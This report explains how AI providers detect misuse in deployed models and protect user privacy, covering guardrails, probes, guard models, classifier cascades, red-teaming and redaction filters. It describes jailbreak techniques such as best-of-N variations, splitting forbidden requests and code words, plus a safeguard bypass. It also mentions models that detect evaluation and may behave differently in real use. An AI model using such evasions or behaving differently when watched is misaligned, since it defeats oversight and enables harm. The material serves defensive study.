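# Monitoring deployed AI services for misuse while protecting user privacy

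## What an AI service records and what it means to monitor it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft run large AI models on computers they control and let the public and other businesses send requests over the internet. Most requests are for ordinary help, such as redrafting a letter, fixing a bug or understanding a symptom. A few come from people who want help with fraud, hacking or weapons. To find those people, the companies run automatic checks on requests and answers as they pass, and they study stored conversations afterwards. Both practices require software to process what everybody writes, and sometimes an employee reads it too.

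A provider is the company that runs a model and answers requests to it. A deployer is a business that builds a product on a provider's model, usually through an API, an interface by which one program sends requests to another. Someone who types into ChatGPT deals directly with OpenAI, with no deployer involved. Someone who types into a bank's help window deals with the bank, which is the deployer, and may not know which company runs the model. In that case, the bank and the provider hold different parts of the record.

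### The path of one request

Suppose a clinic offers its patients an assistant built on a provider's model, and a patient asks it to move her appointment because a new drug makes her dizzy.

The patient logs in first, so the clinic knows who she is. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises deployers to generally require users to register and log in, and adds that asking for a credit card or ID card lowers the risk further. The provider sees the clinic's account, with its billing details and usage statistics, and need not learn the patient's name. OpenAI recommends that the clinic attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a string made by hashing her username or email address, which gives the same scrambled result every time and is hard to reverse. The provider can then tell that one unnamed person sent forty requests, and can block that person without cutting off the clinic. The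 identifiers are optional, though. A login also doesn't prove who is using an account, since some of the misuse described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* involved stolen credentials of business customers.

The request then goes through the input guardrail, an automatic check that can stop or change it before it takes effect. Microsoft's Foundry platform does this with classifiers, which are models that score text for categories such as violence or self-harm. When a score crosses a threshold, the guardrail either blocks the request or attaches a note and lets it through. OpenAI similarly sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and may hold back the answer to a suspect user while it runs further checks.

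The model itself stores no requests or answers, and Microsoft describes the models it hosts as stateless in this sense. If the assistant remembers what the patient wrote a minute ago, another component has saved the earlier messages and sent them to the model again. OpenAI calls this saved data "application state" and treats it separately from the logs it keeps to detect abuse, so the two can be kept for different lengths of time.

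To move the appointment, the model has to reach the clinic's calendar through a tool call, which is a request to another program. A system that works through a task with such calls is an agent. Microsoft offers guardrails at two further points for agents, one on the action and data that the agent is about to send to the tool and one on whatever the tool returns. Both are still in preview, and they are easy to leave out. An agent's guardrail settings fully override those of the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, an agent has a violence check on the user's input and on the final output but none in between, so its tool traffic is not scanned. If the tool belongs to an outside company, that company receives what the model sent and keeps it under its own rules.

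The output guardrail then checks the finished answer, which travels to the clinic's software and from there to the patient.

By this time several organisations may hold a copy of the exchange. By default, OpenAI keeps an abuse-monitoring log for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a safety need requires it. The log may contain the request, the response and the classifiers' results, though approved customers can have the content left out. The clinic decides what it keeps itself. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains that a deployer on Amazon's Bedrock platform, where businesses rent models from many makers, can collect the full request, the full response and the metadata in its own account. This log is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitoring foundation models with Amazon CloudWatch*, so a deployer that never switches it on may have a less complete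 record of its users' conversations than the company it rents the model from.

Bedrock also shows that the provider can be a different company from the one that made the model. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that it stores and processes the retained traffic itself and does not share it with the model makers. If a classifier flags a conversation with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock, any human reviewer works for AWS.

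The last step is later analysis. Microsoft's algorithms look for recurring signs of abuse in a customer's traffic, and when they find some, the system may select a sample of requests and answers for review. AI models review the sample first, and employees follow where necessary. Those employees can open only material that is flagged or part of a suspicious pattern, one request at a time, after a manager has approved the access. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes similar controls for the company's most capable models. Staff have no access by default, only a small set of approved reviewers can get it, and every access is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot alter. These are the companies' own descriptions. If they are accurate, an employee will probably never read the dizzy patient's message, but software has examined it and at least one copy may be stored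 for weeks.

### What counts as monitoring

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of this field in March 2026, under the number AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, define monitoring as any type of measurement of an AI system once it is in at least partial working operation. Tracking, evaluation, data collection and information gathering all qualify, and the measurement may be continuous but need not be. They limit the term to the system and the components it directly interacts with, which leaves out economic trends and the spread of AI through society. They distinguish six categories:

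- Functionality monitoring measures whether the system still works as intended.
- Operational monitoring measures whether the infrastructure delivers a consistent level of service.
- Human factors monitoring measures how people and the system interact, including whether the outputs are good and the system is transparent to its users.
- Security monitoring measures where the system is vulnerable to attack and misuse.
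- Compliance monitoring measures whether the system keeps to laws, regulations, standards and guidelines.
- Large-scale impacts monitoring measures properties with wide effects downstream, such as whether the system promotes human flourishing.

Searching for people who misuse a model is mainly security monitoring, but it also involves compliance where privacy rules limit what a company may keep and read. The two categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge of their categories generally. They put weak tracking of terms-of-service violations under compliance, but the example one participant gave was the use of modified models to make child sexual abuse material, which is clearly misuse.

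The evidence comes from three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and from a review of 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers. The findings describe practitioners' concerns well, but they do not measure how well any monitoring system performs. The review covers papers only through June 2025.

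One barrier they record is that monitoring may itself infringe security and privacy. Participants asked how anyone could review system logs while preserving privacy, and a hard case from the literature is the use of language models in therapy apps. They also take from the literature that even when an identifier reveals nothing about a user, timestamps and details of the activity around it can be enough for an outsider to work out who the person is. This applies to the clinic's hashed identifier, which doesn't contain the patient's name, because her messages mention a drug, a clinic and an appointment date.

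Rao and colleagues value testing before release but argue that even thorough testing cannot replace monitoring. Most tests take place in controlled settings that miss the variety of real use. A model can also respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. For misuse, testers can find out whether a model will answer a dangerous question, but not who will later ask it or whether that person will use a stolen account. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of security controls, therefore treats live operation as a separate phase, with controls that include input filtering and regular audits of interactions.

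### Live checks and later analysis

A guardrail acts before an answer takes effect, so it can prevent harm, while reviewing logs later can't take back instructions a user already has. But a guardrail may have little context to work with. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. A systems administrator might ask either question in the course of normal work, and the questions begin to look like preparation for an attack only when they are seen together.

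A check on single requests also misses repetition. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If a guardrail that judged each request separately had a 99% chance of blocking each variation, independent of the rest, an attacker who sent 300 would still get at least one through about 95% of the time. In a log, 300 near-copies of one request from one account are hard to overlook.

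Anthropic argues that analysing each interaction separately and discarding it at once is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse runs across sessions and accounts. OpenAI likewise accepts in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks may show only across several interactions. Neither company's announcement gives a figure for how much misuse this wider view catches, so their case rests on reasoning and examples. In the summer of 2026, the two companies differed over who must hold the data. Anthropic began to require 30 days' storage for its most capable models. OpenAI previewed a system meant to preserve zero data retention, an agreement under which the provider does not store a customer's requests and answers after serving them. Anthropic has since announced its own design that lets customers hold the logs.

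Live checks do not depend on the outcome of that dispute. Some customers have temporary permission to use Anthropic's newest models without retention, but under the terms in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, real-time classifiers still run on their traffic. Their traffic is, however, left out of the later review across many requests.

### Counting hits and mistakes

Four numbers describe how well a detector performs, whether it works live or on logs. In the invented example below, a provider handles 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are misuse.

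| | Misuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all conversations that are misuse, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of misuse that the detector flags, 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are misuse, 90 of 1,089, or about 8%.

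So a detector that catches nine abusers in ten and errs on only one harmless conversation in a hundred is still wrong about eleven times out of twelve when it raises a flag. The reason is that harmless conversations outnumber the others so heavily. In general,

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

If misuse were ten times rarer, the same detector's precision would fall below 1%. For half the flags to be correct at the original base rate, the false-positive rate would have to drop to about 0.09%, or one mistake in every 1,110 harmless conversations.

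A real provider cannot fill in the whole table, either. It can review the flagged conversations and count how many were misuse, but to find the ten it missed, someone would have to search the unflagged conversations and read nearly 10,000 innocent ones for each miss. More generally, Rao and colleagues report that after release, labels that give the true answer are often late, costly or unavailable.

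These mistakes do more harm here than in a spam filter because the conversations can contain sensitive information. OpenAI's business customers handle health data, financial records, confidential plans and unpublished research. Anthropic's customers said that only certain people may lawfully see some of their material, including privileged legal material and drug-safety reports. The evidence of misuse is in the same text, and a provider cannot look for bad intent without examining private details, because those details often show whether the intent is bad. For example, a question about how much of a drug is dangerous could come from a poisoner or from the clinic's dizzy patient, and a reviewer would have to read about the patient's illness to tell which.

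## Input and output guardrails that act in real time

A guardrail has to check every request while the user waits, so its price and speed matter almost as much as its accuracy. The simplest methods cost almost nothing, while checking a request with a second model as capable as the main one can double the cost of serving it. The sections below cover the methods roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and then how providers combine them.

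### Word and pattern rules

The guardrail that needs the least computation compares text with a list of forbidden words, or with patterns such as the usual form of a web address. This works for strings that never vary, such as a known malicious link. It fails for most misuse because it matches spelling rather than meaning. A rule that blocks the name of a dangerous drug would block a clinic's dizzy patient as well as a poisoner, and would miss anyone who avoids the word. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which attackers got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which no list of chemicals would catch.

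Very small classifiers need slightly more computation. Meta's *Prompt Guard* page describes two, with 22 million and 86 million parameters, the numbers set during training. Both detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and prompt injection, where text planted in the model's input tries to override its instructions. Meta suggests the smaller one for English text on limited hardware, while acknowledging that it stops slightly fewer attacks. Both were trained on known attacks, so they may miss new ones. They are also unsuited to catching harmful questions that are asked plainly.

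### Probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations, which the model uses to predict the next token. A probe is a small classifier that scores harmfulness from these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results.

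The probe adds almost no computation because the model computes the activations anyway. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the same token through a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. But a probe works only on the model it was trained on, and building one requires access to that model's internals, which a deployer renting a model through an API doesn't have.

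Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes on requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They looked only for cyberattacks and checked only users' requests, not the model's answers. The table compares a basic linear probe, the probe they selected for further experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

| | Linear probe, averaged | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
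|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

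The basic probe averages its scores over all tokens, so one harmful request inside a large amount of computer code barely changes the average. Using the highest single score avoids this, but in a very long text some token will usually score high by chance. One probe of this type flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The selected probe averages scores within ten-token windows and uses the highest window average. It was trained only on short prompts, and training directly on long ones was 22 times as expensive.

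The last two rows are the weak point. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google DeepMind still used the findings to put probes into the live Gemini service.

A probe is also too inaccurate to refuse requests on its own. If one request in a thousand were misuse, as in the earlier invented example, about 12% of the selected probe's flags would be correct, based on its figures for short prompts.

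### Guard models with a fixed list of harms

A guard model, such as one from Meta's well-known Llama Guard family, is a separate language model trained to sort text into categories of harm. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the prompt contains a list of unsafe categories and the conversation, with one version for checking the user's message and another for checking the answer. The model returns a verdict and the codes of any categories violated. Mozilla's documentation page *Llama Guard* notes that Mozilla's software gets no numerical score from the model, which leaves a deployer without a simple setting for making the check stricter.

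Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, has a third verdict, "controversial", between safe and unsafe, which lets a deployer decide how to treat doubtful cases. The standard version also gives a category of harm and, for answers, reports whether the model refused. The smallest Qwen3Guard model has 0.6 billion parameters and the largest has 8 billion. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, used the largest.

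These models miss many unsafe answers. On Meta's in-house test set, Llama Guard 4 flagged 69% of unsafe English answers and 11% of safe ones, according to the model card hosted by NVIDIA. On multilingual text, it flagged 43% of unsafe answers and 3% of safe ones. If one conversation in a thousand involved misuse, the English rates would produce about 11,000 false flags and 69 correct ones per 100,000 conversations. Real traffic is probably easier to classify than a test set full of borderline cases, but the false-positive rate would have to be far lower before anyone could use these flags to block requests.

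The fixed list of categories is also a limitation. A guard model trained to recognise general categories such as violent crime has had little training in distinguishing a chemistry student's question from a weapon-maker's.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to distinguish more precisely between acceptable and harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They began with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language listing what to allow and what to block. The chemical-weapons version allows explanations of high-school chemistry but blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals.

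Sharma and colleagues then used the rules to generate training examples. A model without safety training wrote requests in each category, along with harmless and harmful answers. Automated tools translated and paraphrased these examples and applied known jailbreak techniques to them, and another model generated more attacks. They trained two language models on the resulting examples, one to score requests and one to score answers. Each estimates the probability of harm, and the system blocks the exchange if either estimate crosses a threshold.

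The process needs few real conversations, which helps protect privacy. The pool of harmless examples came from outside contractors rather than users of Anthropic's service. The team did use 5,000 real conversations to measure how often the finished system refused people, so testing still involved private text.

Written rules also make the classifier easier to change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes such a revision for Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable public models. Anthropic rewrote the rules with more detailed exemptions for harmless uses, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In testing, the new version intervened on biology questions about 85% less often. The work took several weeks, which is slow if a new form of misuse is already spreading.

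### Models that read a policy and reason about it

Some classifiers read a written policy along with the text they check, so a deployer can change what the guardrail blocks by editing the policy instead of retraining the classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, works this way. According to Mozilla's page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the model reasons about whether the text breaks the deployer's policy and ends its reply with a verdict of violation or safe. A reviewer can check the reasoning when a verdict looks wrong.

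OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number. On an older OpenAI moderation test, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 82.9%, against 79.8% for the much larger GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. On ToxicChat, another public test, it scored 79.3% and GPT-5 scored 81.0%. Long and overlapping policies are harder. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that gpt-oss-safeguard was 46.3% accurate on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, against 43.2% for GPT-5.

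According to the report, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and the model's reasoning takes time and computing power. Maginative reports that OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing power on safety reasoning in some recent launches. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* therefore recommends the model where the subject is highly nuanced, labelled examples are scarce, or a good explanation matters more than a quick reply.

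Sharma and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared their trained classifiers with a Claude model that was given only instructions and, in one variant, reasoned first. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks, refused fewer ordinary users and cost less. But the Claude model had no special training in applying policies, so the comparison is stronger evidence against using simple instructions than against gpt-oss-safeguard.

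### Stopping an answer partway

A chatbot usually displays its answer as it generates it, one token at a time. If a guardrail checks only the finished answer, the user has already seen the text by then, unless the service withholds it until the check is done. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) notes that most open guard models have this problem. Qwen3Guard's streaming version checks each token as it is generated, so the service can cut off the answer at any point.

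The classifier must therefore judge an answer that does not exist yet in full. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to do so by labelling only complete answers. For an answer of T tokens with the label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the classifier produces a probability p_t after each token t. This is its estimate, from the first t tokens, that the full answer will be harmful. Training penalises the gap between p_t and y at every position:

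loss = Σ (t = 1 to T) of the cross-entropy between y and p_t, plus a term that keeps the model close to ordinary language prediction.

In use, the answer stops at the first token where p_t exceeds the threshold, so whether an answer is stopped depends on its highest score. To reflect this, Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced p_t during training with the highest probability so far in the answer. *NExT-Guard* (2026), a paper on streaming safeguards, likewise counts an answer as unsafe if the check flags it at any point.

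Stopping an answer whenever a single token's score crosses the threshold gives a long answer many chances to set off a false alarm. Suppose each token of a harmless answer had an independent one in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold. About 1% of harmless 1,000-token answers would then be cut off. The scores of neighbouring tokens are not really independent, but one odd token can still end a harmless answer.

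During training, Cunningham and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging each of their probe's scores with those of the 15 tokens before it, so that only consistent evidence triggers a stop. They also change how the training penalty treats each position. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same polite sentence, and a probe trained to classify every position correctly would learn to give that sentence a probability of harm near 50%. They therefore weight each position by exp(z_t/τ), where z_t is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly high scores dominate. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless and raise its score when the harmful part begins. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer brings a heavy penalty.

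*Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes another system, StreamGuard, that scores the risk of an answer from its beginning. It uses a debounced trigger, a rule meant to ignore momentary spikes.

Cutting off an answer doesn't retract what the user has already read, so the software around the classifier has to act promptly. In one of Anthropic's tests, the classifier flagged the text, but a fault let up to 128 more tokens reach the user, and the attacker seemed to have beaten the system completely.

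### Judging request and answer together

The first Constitutional Classifiers used one model to check requests and another to check answers. Cunningham and colleagues found two ways around them. An attacker could get past the request classifier by scattering a forbidden request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text and having the model reassemble it. An attacker could also tell the model to use code words, so that the answer looked innocent to the answer classifier, which did not receive those instructions.

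Such tricks make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science questions dropped from 74% to 32% with one trick and 49% with another. But the gap between the two suggests that a better trick could preserve more of the model's ability.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier. It scores the request first, then scores the answer together with the request as the answer is generated. An answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless alone, but not when read with a request that defines the phrase as code for chemical reagents.

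Red-teamers, who attack a system at its developer's invitation, tested both designs by trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the old pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate.

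With only two such attacks, the difference could be due to chance. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four, and two or fewer would still occur about one time in five. The two designs also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. Later tests make the result more convincing. Across all three systems that Cunningham and colleagues built around exchange classifiers, red-teamers found 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, even though the questions and rewards changed during testing.

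The exchange classifier used a larger model to read the answers, which increased the computation required for the safeguards by 50%.

### Passing suspicious traffic to a costlier check

A cascade brings the cost down. A cheap check reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If the cheap check costs c₁ per request, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share p of requests goes on to the second stage, then

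average cost per request = c₁ + p × c₂.

Suppose the expensive classifier costs $3 per thousand requests and the cheap one $1. Sending a million requests through the expensive classifier would cost $3,000. If the cheap one screens them all and passes 10% to the expensive one, the total cost is $1,000 + 0.10 × $3,000 = $1,300.

The proportions come from the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, whose first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The first stage accounts for $1,000 of the $1,300, or 77%, so making it cheaper would save much more than escalating fewer requests. In the final version, a probe that added almost no cost replaced the first stage and escalated 5.5% of traffic. At the invented prices, this reduces the bill to about $165, roughly an eighth of the previous one. Cunningham and colleagues also measured an eightfold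 reduction.

The lightweight first stage can tolerate many false alarms because they trigger a second check, not a refusal. But the second stage never examines content the first doesn't flag, so the cascade's recall can't exceed the first stage's. If the first stage caught 95% of misuse and the second caught 90% of the misuse it received, the cascade would catch 85.5%. Providers therefore set the first stage to flag content even on weak evidence of misuse.

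In the Anthropic system, the final score in the second stage is a weighted sum, 55% from the probe and 45% from the larger classifier. The two make different mistakes, perhaps because the probe works from the model's internal numbers and the classifier from the text, and together they stopped more attacks than either did alone.

Google's design lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. Only the uncertain cases in between go to a full language model. Kramár and colleagues report that this combination made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap at most settings, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

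OpenAI has used a cascade, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, in which a fast classifier decides whether a text concerns biology and, if it does, a more compute-intensive check follows. A biology student's homework would routinely get the second check in this system, while in Anthropic's version it should get one only if something about it resembles an attack.

### How well the guardrails held

Sharma and colleagues tested the first Constitutional Classifiers by inviting 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. They offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. About 183 of those invited took an active part, working an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, but none described a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded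 model would give.

That system was too strict to use, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a milder version focused on chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks. Adding these classifiers to Claude's safety training cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations, and required 23.7% more computing.

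Human attackers spent thousands of hours on one system, but the low refusal rate comes from a different one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs in turn, with these results:

| System | Computing cost (first = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
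|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours and made 198,000 attempts to break the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. For a month, the classifiers also scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any requests. They would have refused one request in 2,000, and some of those requests may have been real misuse. Anthropic estimates that the classifiers add roughly 1% to the computation needed for a model the size of Claude Opus 4.

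These are large improvements, and the fall in cost is the most certain. The security figures are less certain because they depend on who was attacking. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, with substantial effort and automated tools. All the figures also concern weapons, a narrow subject that few ordinary users ask about. A guardrail against fraud or hacking has to separate misuse from work that many people do every day.

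### Guardrails on the models of 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, lists new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on building rival frontier models. When a classifier fires, a less capable model answers instead. This is milder than a refusal because a user flagged by mistake still gets help.

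Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Fewer than one session in twenty therefore had a fallback, compared with one request in 2,000 in the weapons test. Sessions and requests are different units, but the gap is still very wide. Science questions were affected most, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93% to 56% when the safeguards interfered.

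Within days of Fable 5's launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and it imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases, but the classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

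Anthropic also tried guardrails that users could not see, for work on frontier AI models, but dropped them within days. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it for gaps, while a hidden one can be targeted more narrowly and cause few false positives. It concluded that hiding the guardrails was the wrong choice, and users can now see when a flagged request falls back.

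By September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* had reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that drop came from a rule change rather than a better classifier, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 often could not do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 adds that the model's guardrails still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5.

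OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes safeguards for GPT-6 Astra that include monitoring that can stop possibly unauthorised activity. It also describes wider access to advanced cybersecurity functions for selected testers.

Selected access deals with requests that no classifier can identify as legitimate or harmful from text alone. Anthropic's published list of what Fable 5 blocks has breaking into systems and writing exploits under "high-risk dual use", because security professionals do both in authorised tests. Whether a request is legitimate depends on who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed, and the conversation may not include either fact.

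### Scoring a text without keeping it

A live guardrail has a privacy advantage because it can score a text and then discard it. In use, the probe in Anthropic's cascade keeps a running average, so it has to carry only one number from each token to the next. A provider could store the score, or just the fact that an exchange crossed the threshold, and delete the text. Its computers would still have processed the patient's message, but there would be no copy for an employee to read or a thief to steal.

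Discarding the text also prevents anyone from examining it later. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards plan paired the live classifiers with more powerful offline ones that look for jailbreaks afterwards, and those need stored conversations. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* lists reducing the guardrails' false positives among the company's reasons for its 30-day storage rule. A live check also covers only one conversation at a time, so a harmful task split across several can get past it.

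## Filters for personal data in requests, answers and logs

A provider that wants to study conversations later can store them with the personal data removed. In this process, called redaction, software finds names, numbers and addresses and replaces them with placeholders. Redaction filters are guardrails too, and they sometimes miss details that identify people or remove details that somebody needed.

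### Where the filters sit

A filter on requests works best in the deployer's software, because if the provider runs it, the original text has already reached the provider's computers. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the deployer's software replaces each name or number with a placeholder before sending the request to the model, so the provider and the logs receive only placeholders. The software can put the real values back when the answer returns.

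A filter on answers checks what the model is about to show the user. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a course chapter on a European Union website, recommends one because large models can memorise personal details from their training data and repeat them word for word. Personal details can also come from an agent's tools. If the clinic's assistant looked up the dizzy patient's appointment, the calendar might also return other patients' names. The filter can't block every address, though, because a patient may be asking where the clinic is.

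A filter on logs redacts a conversation before it is stored or before a reviewer opens it. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that can do this, and it uses a specially trained version in its own work. Users don't have to wait for a log filter to finish, so it can be slower and more thorough, but it doesn't limit the personal data that the live system processes.

### Patterns and checksums

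Suppose an online shop's assistant receives this message:

> Ruth Okafor here. You charged card 4111 1111 1111 1111 twice for order 2024 0611 0087 3415. Text me on 412-555-0148 and don't write to 9 Harbor Road, because Albanir opens the mail and mustn't know I'm leaving. I'm the only vet on an island with one ferry a week, and I had twins in March.

The simplest filter looks for text of a certain shape, such as ten digits for an American phone number, or a house number followed by a capitalised word and "Road". Here two numbers have the sixteen digits of a payment card, but a checksum called the Luhn rule can tell them apart. The filter doubles every second digit, starting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all sixteen resulting numbers. For a valid card number, the total must be a multiple of 10. Ruth's card number gives 30 and passes, while the order number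 gives 52 and fails.

A random number still passes one time in ten. The check on international bank account numbers (IBANs) is stricter, and only about one random number in 97 passes. The software moves the first four characters to the end, turns letters into numbers and divides by 97, and the remainder must be 1. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a test of redaction tools in 25 languages, includes both rules in its list of more than 4,000 formats of personal data.

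No pattern describes a name. But Ruth has logged in, so the shop can search the message for the name on her account. This much is left:

> PERSON here. You charged card CARD twice for order 2024 0611 0087 3415. Text me on PHONE and don't write to ADDRESS, because Albanir opens the mail and mustn't know I'm leaving. I'm the only vet on an island with one ferry a week, and I had twins in March.

Yashwant and colleagues tested this combination on 100 artificial CVs containing 900 pieces of personal data. It removed 800 of them, typically taking 0.2 milliseconds per CV. The 100 it missed were all names of referees, whom the system had no record of. Albanir has no record of referees either.

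### Named-entity recognition

A named-entity recogniser is a trained model that labels words as a person, a place, an organisation or none of these, based partly on the words around them. In "Albanir opens the mail", the words after the name suggest a person, so a filter using a good recogniser would mask the name.

When Yashwant and colleagues added a recogniser, the filter caught all 900 items. The fastest version took about 13 milliseconds, compared with nine seconds for a typical call to a language model, so speed is no reason to leave the recogniser out. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the CVs all had the same layout and used only five referees' names, and the team had to write a list of exceptions after the recogniser labelled "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person.

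Vats and colleagues set a much harder test, with 51 types of personal data. Presidio, Microsoft's open tool that combines patterns with a recogniser, found only 7% of the most sensitive items, which include health details, religion and dates of birth. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model, found 77%. Part of the gap arises because Presidio lacks built-in rules for some types of data. Yashwant and colleagues, who also used Presidio, had to add their own rules for street addresses and dates of birth.

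OpenAI's Privacy Filter caught 98% of the personal-data tokens in a standard test. OpenAI (2026) also reports in the model card that the filter depends heavily on nearby clues, such as "my home number is". The table gives the filter's recall on artificial English examples.

| | No clue | Clue before the item | Clue after the item |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Names | 89% | 99% | 96% |
| Phone numbers | 32% | 92% | 57% |
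| Addresses | 21% | 41% | 37% |
| All eight categories | 58% | 86% | 71% |

Filters miss more personal data when it is spelled unusually. Recall was 67% when people wrote digits as words and 63% when they put odd spaces into a number or name. In a separate test on other languages, recall ranged from 80% in Hausa to 93% in Portuguese.

The filter can also remove too much. In OpenAI's demonstration, it masks a product's launch date and a project file number in a business email. It might well mask Ruth's order number too, which the shop needs to find the double charge.

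### Language models that rewrite the text

A deployer can also tell a language model to remove anything that might identify the customer. The model can then rephrase the message instead of blanking out words:

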